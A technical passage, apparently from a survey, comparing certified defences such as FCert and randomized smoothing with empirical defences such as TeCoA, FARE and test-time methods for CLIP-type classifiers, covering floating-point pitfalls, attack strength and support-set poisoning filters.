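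The user has to choose $T$ from what they know about where the pictures came from, because a large $T^*$ is not evidence that few examples were altered. In the third row of the table, the attacker replaced all five cats with copies of the query, and the wrong answer "cat" now has a certificate at $T=2$. That certificate is valid for the received set, but it doesn't cover the clean set, which is five replacements away.

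A user can act on answers with $T^* \ge T$ and send the rest to a person. To measure how often the certified answers are right, the user needs labelled queries from a source the attacker can't reach.

### Floating-point error

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built a classifier that exploits the difference. It takes a single number $x$ and checks whether $(x-a)+a$ equals $x$ for a fixed $a = 210/255$, which is always true in exact arithmetic. On a computer, numbers made by adding noise to $a$ nearly always pass the check, while those made by adding noise to 0 pass only 46% of the time. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and 100,000 noisy copies, randomized smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26 around $a$, but the smoothed classifier gives a different answer at 0, which is only 0.82 away.

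The same trick works on images. Voráček and Hein merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two and constructed a classifier with 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 test images. Yet each of those images has an adversarial example within distance 1. A dishonest vendor who knew the test set could use such a classifier for the test images and an ordinary network for all others.

The problem doesn't show up in ordinary accuracy figures. A warning sign is very large radii that shrink when the tester rounds the noisy pixels before classifying them. Voráček and Hein fix the problem by rounding every noisy pixel to a whole brightness level and drawing the rounded noise directly from random integers. In the one-number example, the procedure then correctly certifies a radius of only 0.6.

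This changed certified accuracy by at most 0.4 points for the ordinary networks they tested on 500 pictures. Certifying an ImageNet picture took 8.67 seconds instead of 8.65 with the same noise for all pictures, but 129 seconds with fresh noise for each. Reusing noise keeps each certificate valid at its stated confidence, although false certificates may then occur together.

Rounding errors can also invalidate certificates that use no noise. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) presents floating-point attacks on certified classifiers and proposes interval arithmetic, which keeps a lower and an upper bound for every computed number. An FCert user can get the same protection by requiring the gap between the two scores to exceed a proven bound on the rounding error.

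### Changing embeddings and resized pictures

A hosted embedding service may return slightly different vectors for the same input, or its provider may replace the model. Repeating the calculation may then give a different $T^*$ or prediction. The user should embed the support set and the query with the same model version, store the vectors and compute the certificate from the stored vectors. After a version change, the user has to embed the support set again, because distances between vectors from different models are not meaningful.

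If embeddings still vary between calls but none moves by more than $\eta$, each Euclidean distance between them changes by at most $2\eta$. FCert's certificate then holds if the gap between its two bounds exceeds $4\eta$. We can estimate $\eta$ from repeated calls, but they can't prove that no embedding will move further.

Smoothing works with a random classifier, but not with one whose output depends on earlier calls. Voráček and Hein describe a classifier that returns 0 for its first million calls and 1 afterwards. A tester who draws all the noisy copies within the first million calls would certify 0 with a large radius, but the output would later change to 1 without any attack.

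A tester who runs the model locally should still record the exact version of its code and a checksum of its weights. The instructions for Wang and colleagues' code, for example, list the Python, CUDA and PyTorch versions but install whatever version of CLIP's code is current.

Resizing a picture before adding the noise can make the reported radius wrong for the original by a large factor, because the certificate covers the array that receives the noise. CIFAR-FS pictures are 32 × 32 pixels, and many encoders expect 224 × 224. If the user enlarges a picture by copying each pixel into a 7 × 7 block and then adds the noise, any change to the small picture becomes seven times as large in l2 distance. A certified radius of 0.55 then covers changes of only 0.079 to the original. If the user instead shrinks a picture by averaging 4 × 4 blocks before adding the noise, the radius for the original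 is four times the reported one.

If the reported radius changes when the tester moves the resizing step, that is a sign of this problem. The simplest fix is to add the noise to the picture at the size the attacker can alter and treat the resizing as part of the classifier. Certificates that allow any replacement of support pictures don't have this problem, because they don't limit the size of a change.

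### Settings and pictures the classifier has seen before

Choosing settings on the test tasks inflates the score. If 20 unrelated settings all had a true certified accuracy of 80%, the best of them would score about 90% on 50 queries by chance alone. Real settings make similar predictions, so the inflation is usually smaller. A setting chosen this way tends to score lower on fresh classes. Choosing every setting on the validation classes and then running the test once avoids the problem. All three image data sets have validation classes, from 16 in CIFAR-FS to 97 in *tiered*ImageNet. Lai and colleagues use only the test classes, and they don't state in their main text which data they used to choose $\lambda$. They found that its value matters little, though, so a large bias is unlikely.

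The separation between training and test classes dates from when encoders were trained only on the training classes, and it doesn't keep test pictures out of a foundation model's training data. CLIP's training data overlaps with the source of CIFAR-FS, and the 142 million images that Meta used to train DINOv2 may also include benchmark pictures. Overlap can make certified accuracy higher on the benchmark than on new pictures, though it doesn't invalidate a certificate.

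If the score drops on recent or private photographs of the same classes, this suggests that the test pictures overlap with the model's training data, although the new photographs may also be harder. If the training data is public, the tester can search it for near-copies of the test pictures and recompute the score without the pictures that have matches. Otherwise, the best remedy is to test on pictures taken after the training data was collected.

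## Comparing certificates with empirical defences

Most published defences for CLIP-type classifiers are empirical, and many report accuracies far above any certified accuracy. But accuracy under tested attacks is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst attack, while certified accuracy is a lower bound. A user therefore can't choose between two defences just by picking the higher accuracy. The comparison also depends on how strong the tested attack was and whether both evaluations allow the attacker the same changes.

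### How the empirical defences work

Adversarial fine-tuning retrains the encoder on attacked pictures. With encoder parameters $\theta$ and a training loss $\mathcal{L}$, it solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

The inner step searches for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most, and the outer step adjusts the encoder to lower the loss on the changed image. TeCoA, one version of this method, uses a classification loss that draws an attacked image's embedding towards that of its class name. FARE uses no labels and keeps the attacked image's embedding close to the original encoder's embedding of the clean image.

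Adversarial prompt tuning freezes the encoder and trains only a few prompt tokens on adversarial images. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* that these prompts are the same for every query and tend to overfit when learned from a few examples.

Distillation trains a student network to reproduce a robust teacher's outputs on attacked images. Training a robust CLIP teacher takes a lot of computation, so Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable*, instead use an ordinary CLIP model whose architecture differs from the student's. This teacher's outputs stay mostly correct because an attack made for one architecture is much less effective on another. With changes of 1/255 per pixel value, attacks made for other CLIP models lowered one CLIP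 model's accuracy by no more than 20% on several data sets. Plain distillation lowered the student's clean accuracy on food photographs from 75% to 61%, so Fu and colleagues first train a version of the student at a low learning rate and then repeatedly average the student's parameters with it. They test zero-shot classification, so the benefit for a few-shot head is unproven.

Test-time defences correct each query without changing the model. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) introduced TTC, which relies on the observation that weak noise moves an attacked image's embedding unusually little. TTC changes the pixels again to push the embedding away from its attacked position. *R-TPT* (2025) and *SS-TPT* (2026) tune the prompt for each query using several augmented views of the image.

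*ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that compares how far weak and stronger noise move the query's embedding. The larger the relative increase in movement, the more noise the defence uses in its correction. It then averages the embeddings of ten noisy copies of the query, and moves the query's embedding to that average and the same distance again in the same direction. It uses a separate score to decide whether to correct the query. The averaging resembles a smoothed encoder, but ten copies are far too few for a certificate, and the smoothing bound doesn't cover noise levels that depend on the query.

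### Published accuracy under attack

Malik and colleagues compared these defences on 12 data sets, classifying with class names and no support set. They attacked the models with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the picture to raise the loss and brings it back within the budget after each step. The budget is an l∞ distance, so every pixel value may change by up to the stated amount. The table gives average accuracy in percent after ten PGD steps.

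| Defence | No attack | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 43.2 | 26.4 | 4.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| FARE | 54.4 | 22.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| TTC | 62.6 | 32.4 | 23.3 | 9.7 | 5.5 |
| SS-TPT | 63.3 | 55.2 | 36.7 | 24.2 | 13.1 |
| ReACT-CLIP | 65.4 | 58.5 | 61.0 | 59.9 | 59.8 |

The test-time defences look much better than the fine-tuned encoders, but they probably faced a weaker attacker. Malik and colleagues made the adversarial images before applying any test-time defence, assuming that the attacker doesn't know about it. The fine-tuned encoders, TeCoA and FARE, have no separate defence step for an attacker to be unaware of, and their near-zero scores at 8/255 suggest that the attack used their own parameters.

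ReACT-CLIP's reported accuracy rises from 58.5% to 61.0% as the budget grows from 1/255 to 4/255. Worst-case accuracy can't rise with the budget, because an attacker who may change each value by 4/255 can still use the 1/255 attack. Worst-case accuracy at 16/255 is therefore at most 58.5% and may be far lower. Malik and colleagues attribute the rise to weak attacks being harder to tell from clean pictures. Their score flags 93.2% of attacked pictures at 1/255 and at least 99.7% at larger budgets. An attacker who knew about the score would try to keep it low.

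*ATAC* (2025) shows how to test for this. It presents another test-time defence and two attacks with full access to the defence's augmentations, decision threshold and correction size. To handle random augmentations, the test averages over many random draws. The paper also runs adapted attacks on TTC and reports how much lower accuracy is than under ordinary PGD. A user should look for such a test before trusting any defence that modifies the query.

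Liu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows their whole defence, CLBP. One small trained network uses the class names to generate extra inputs for the image encoder, and another uses the resulting image embedding to adjust the prompt. CLBP then combines the predictions for 32 augmented views. These are the accuracies on ImageNet under ten-step PGD at 1/255.

| Defence | No attack | Under attack |
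|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 1.2% |
| TeCoA | 34.9% | 18.9% |
| FARE | 48.8% | 14.0% |
| Adversarially learned prompts (FAP) | 55.2% | 22.3% |
| CLBP | 66.0% | 58.4% |

CLBP's theorem does not give a certified radius, although it can look like a certificate. It bounds how far a change $\delta$ to the query can move the final embedding, by $L_x\|\delta\|/(1-q)$, but the constants $L_x$ and $q$ are assumed. Liu and colleagues estimated $q$ from held-out examples, whereas a certificate would need proven upper bounds on both constants for the actual encoder.

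### When a stronger attack lowers the figure

A better attack can greatly reduce an empirical robustness score without a larger perturbation budget. Xia and colleagues tested FARE and TeCoA as encoders for LLaVA-1.5, a chat model that processes images through a CLIP-type encoder. With FARE, LLaVA captioned 44% of the images correctly under M-Attack at 16/255, but 19% under FOA, a newer attack. With TeCoA, the figure fell from 51% to 21%.

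Even a better choice of step size can make a large difference to an attack's results. Xia and colleagues smoothed and stabilised CLIP embeddings with added networks, then ran two attacks that had full access to the encoder and those networks. They counted how many embeddings kept a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the clean embedding.

| l2 budget | Still close under PGD | Still close under APGD |
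|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 98.0% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 58.2% |
| 8 | 79.8% | 5.4% |
| 16 | 34.2% | 0.6% |

APGD is a version of PGD that adapts its step size. Testing with PGD alone at a budget of 8 would have given 79.8%, about fifteen times the APGD figure. A stronger attack can't lower the certified share in this way, but that share is only 37.2% at a budget of 0.5, where neither attack moved any embedding out of range.

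Supporters of empirical testing can reply that standard attacks have made such mistakes less common. AutoAttack, the suite that includes APGD, combines several attacks that the tester doesn't need to tune. RobustBench, a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack, is meant for models that have usable gradients, use no randomness and do no optimization at test time. Most test-time defences don't meet these conditions, but TeCoA and FARE do, so their AutoAttack results are unlikely to change much later.

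Malik and colleagues ran AutoAttack on nine of their data sets. For all seven test-time defences they compared, the result is within about four points of the result under C&W, a ten-step attack. However, both attacks targeted the undefended model, and once that model gives the wrong answer, a stronger optimizer has little left to improve. Agreement between the attacks therefore does not show how well the defences would withstand an attacker who targets them. ReACT-CLIP even scored slightly higher under AutoAttack than under C&W at every budget.

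### Filtering poisoned examples

The usual empirical defence against poisoning is a filter that removes suspicious support examples. Deep k-NN, one of the filters that Wang and colleagues cite, removes examples whose labels disagree with those of their nearest neighbours in the embedding space.

This can fail badly with few examples. In the 2-way 3-shot example from the first section, the attacker moves a cat to (0, 0), and the prototype rule then labels the dog query "cat". Suppose a filter removes an example if its two nearest neighbours both have a different label. The altered cat's nearest neighbours are the cat at (−1, −1) and the dog at (1, −1), so the filter keeps it. But the nearest neighbours of the dog at (1, −1) are now the altered cat and the cat at (−1, −1), so the filter removes a clean dog. This moves the dog prototype to (2.5, 0.5) and increases its squared distance to the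 query from 2.65 to 4.45. The cat prototype's squared distance stays at 2.05, so the filter increases the margin in favour of the wrong label.

A filter can work well against an attack that leaves an obvious outlier, and a large data set gives it more neighbours to compare. But an attacker who knows the filter's rule can choose examples that pass it. Wang and colleagues cite *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, an earlier study of this problem, as a reason to prefer certificates.

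### Putting the budgets on one scale

Most empirical papers on CLIP limit the l∞ distance, while smoothing certificates limit the l2 distance. The table converts one into the other with the $\sqrt d$ rule from the section on voting over noisy copies.

| Change to every value | l2 distance at 224 × 224 | l2 distance at 32 × 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1.52 | 0.22 |
| 4/255 | 6.09 | 0.87 |
| 8/255 | 12.2 | 1.74 |
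| 16/255 | 24.3 | 3.48 |

On a 224 × 224 image, a certificate for 4/255 would need a radius of 6.09. Even if the classifier gave 100,000 noisy copies the same label, reaching that radius would require noise with $\sigma$ of about 1.6 on pixels that range from 0 to 1, which leaves very little of the image recognisable.

Converting between l2 and l∞ budgets doesn't make them equivalent. An l2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change a single pixel value by half its range, which an l∞ budget of 4/255 forbids. A defence tested only against l∞ attacks may therefore be weak against a change that the certificate covers. The fairest test runs an l2 attack at the certified radius on both classifiers, adapted to each and using the same queries.

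For the same queries and budget, a classifier is more robust than another if its certified accuracy is higher than the other's accuracy under attack. This holds even if the attack was weak, because a stronger one could only lower the other classifier's accuracy. If the certified accuracy is lower, the comparison doesn't show which classifier is more robust, because the certified classifier may be much more accurate under real attacks than its certificate can prove, and the other may be much less accurate under an attack that nobody has tried.

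Certificates do better in such a comparison than their small radii suggest. Carlini and colleagues, discussed in the section on voting over noisy copies, certified 29.5% of ImageNet pictures at radius 2. This radius covers every attack at 1/255, where Liu and colleagues measured an accuracy of 18.9% for TeCoA and 14.0% for FARE. The figures show that a guarantee at 1/255 is possible at a useful accuracy. They don't show that smoothing is the better method for a given encoder, because Carlini and colleagues used a much larger classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, together with a large diffusion model. At 4/255, smoothing has no comparable certificate, and TeCoA and FARE average below 5% accuracy in Malik and colleagues' test.

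The comparison should also cover clean accuracy and computation. On Malik and colleagues' 12 data sets, TeCoA lowers clean accuracy by 23 points, FARE by 12 and ReACT-CLIP by about one. The main difference in computation is how many times each query passes through the encoder.

| Defence | Preparation | Work per query | Attacks with a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, FARE | Adversarial training of the encoder | 1 pass | None |
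| ReACT-CLIP | One calibration | 4 passes, or 14 if it corrects the query | None |
| R-TPT | None | 0.20 s with 16 views, 0.58 s with 64 | None |
| FCert | None | 1 pass | Replacing up to $T$ support examples |
| Randomized smoothing | Often a trained denoiser | Usually 10,000 passes or more | Any query change within the radius |

More computation per query doesn't always improve accuracy under attack by much. On UCF101, a dataset of human actions, *R-TPT* reports that increasing the number of views from 16 to 64 raised this accuracy from 40.0% to 41.0% and nearly tripled the running time.

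### FCert against undefended classifiers

Wang and colleagues compare FCert's certified accuracy with the accuracy of the prototype rule and the linear probe under feature collision, an attack that makes a support picture's embedding resemble the query's. The individual attack also replaces pictures of the true class. They attack the prototype rule by using PGD to find a replacement whose embedding is as far as possible from the query's, and the linear probe by swapping in pictures of another class and keeping the original label.

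FCert's certified accuracy was higher than the other two classifiers' accuracy under attack, so on these queries it is more robust than either at the budgets it can certify, and stronger attacks could only widen the gap.

However, the classifiers compared with FCert had no defence, such as filtering the support set or limiting the influence of an outlier. Wang and colleagues also tried a small neural network as the head and fine-tuned the whole encoder. These classifiers did about as well under attack as the linear probe, though fine-tuning sometimes scored very low because it overfitted the few examples. The experiment therefore shows that a user shouldn't leave a few-shot classifier undefended if poisoning is a realistic threat. It didn't compare FCert with a good empirical defence, which would require attacks adapted to each filter.

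FCert still has a strong practical case because its guarantee requires almost no loss of accuracy or extra time. Empirical defences are usually faster or more accurate than certified ones, but they have hardly any room to improve on FCert when only a few support examples have been replaced.

### Smoothed embeddings against adversarially trained encoders

Xia and colleagues compare Feature-Space Smoothing, which averages the embeddings of noisy copies, with TeCoA and FARE. They asked LLaVA to classify 500 images from ten ImageNet classes and attacked the images at 16/255 with access to the encoder and the added networks. The table gives accuracy in percent. AttackVLM is an older attack on models like LLaVA.

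| Encoder | No attack | M-Attack | FOA | AttackVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.4 | 8.2 | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Original, smoothed | 92.4 | 84.8 | 87.2 | 87.0 |
| FARE | 93.4 | 55.4 | 24.8 | 25.8 |
| FARE, smoothed | 93.4 | 75.6 | 66.2 | 68.0 |
| TeCoA | 88.2 | 67.4 | 29.0 | 33.6 |
| TeCoA, smoothed | 88.2 | 70.6 | 58.8 | 56.4 |

Smoothing the original encoder gave the best accuracy under all three attacks and did not reduce accuracy on clean images. Most of the improvement came from the averaging, since accuracy under FOA was still 70.4% without the denoiser and feature mapper.

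None of these figures is certified. Xia and colleagues averaged only eight noisy copies to keep the model fast. With so few copies, the sampling allowance from the section on averaging embeddings would be 1.67 at 99.9% confidence, more than the length of any averaged embedding. The attack's budget corresponds to an l2 distance of about 24 at 224 × 224 pixels, far larger than any radius certified at the noise level they used, $\sigma = 0.25$. LLaVA also answers in text, which the certificate for the embedding doesn't cover. The experiment therefore compares two empirical defences, although one uses a method that can give certificates in other settings.

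The smoothed encoder may also have had an easier test. All three attacks were designed to make the model give one particular wrong answer, and Xia and colleagues ran each in its original best configuration. An attack that accepts any wrong answer and averages its gradient over many draws of the noise could well lower the score. In their separate ImageNet test, APGD with an l2 budget of 16 moved 99.4% of the smoothed CLIP embeddings away from their clean versions, yet a trained head still classified 86.2% of the pictures correctly, about the same as at a budget of 0.5. Because APGD was designed to change the embedding rather than the class, an attack on the class score might do much more damage.

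Getting a certificate from this system would take far longer than the reported test. LLaVA takes 0.89 seconds per picture with eight copies and 4.04 seconds with 64, which is about 0.056 seconds for each extra copy. At that rate, 10,000 copies would take more than nine minutes per picture.

### Choosing and combining defences

When support examples come from an untrusted source, a certified rule such as FCert is the natural choice, or the zero-shot classifier if it is accurate enough. For small changes to the query, smoothing makes sense when each answer matters and the user can wait for it, as with a single medical scan or a disputed decision. Smoothing is too slow for a service that has to answer thousands of queries a second. Such a service would do better with a FARE-type encoder, as long as the user accepts that it protects mainly against changes of around 1/255.

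For changes of 4/255 or more to a full-sized picture, the user has only empirical defences. Smoothing with a few copies has the best published results among defences whose parameters the attacker could use, but it needs harder tests. Test-time defences such as ReACT-CLIP suit cases where the attacker doesn't know about them, for instance when someone reuses adversarial pictures made for public CLIP models. They are a poor choice if the attacker can study the system.

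The two kinds of defence can often be combined. FCert's proof works with any fixed encoder, so a user can build it on FARE's embeddings as long as the adversarial training doesn't use the support set. The certificate then covers replaced support examples, while the encoder gives some unproven protection against changes to the query. FCert also allows test-time corrections of the query that don't use the support set, since the proof takes the query's embedding as given.

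A filter needs more care. In the earlier example, one altered cat picture made the filter remove a clean dog picture, so one alteration changed two entries of the filtered set. An FCert certificate computed after such a filter doesn't hold at the stated $T$. A filter that tests each picture separately, say by comparing its similarity to the class name with a fixed threshold, avoids this problem. If it replaces each rejected embedding with a fixed vector, $T$ altered pictures still change at most $T$ embeddings, and the proof still holds.

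A smoothing certificate stays valid if the empirical defence runs separately on every noisy copy, but this multiplies the computation. Running ReACT-CLIP on each of 10,000 copies could take 140,000 passes. A fine-tuned encoder avoids this extra computation, though it may not help. In the LLaVA test, smoothing the original encoder worked better than smoothing FARE at 16/255. At 32/255, FARE did better, with 48.4% under FOA against 35.2% for the original encoder. Xia and colleagues trained the added networks on the original encoder and reused them for FARE, so training them for FARE might change the result at 16/255.

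Two empirical defences can also overlap. *R-TPT* reports that its prompt tuning helps less on a TeCoA encoder than on ordinary CLIP. *SS-TPT* averaged only 18.1% under attack on a TeCoA encoder, although this was the best result among the test-time methods compared. The gains from separate tests don't simply add up, so the user has to attack the combined system.
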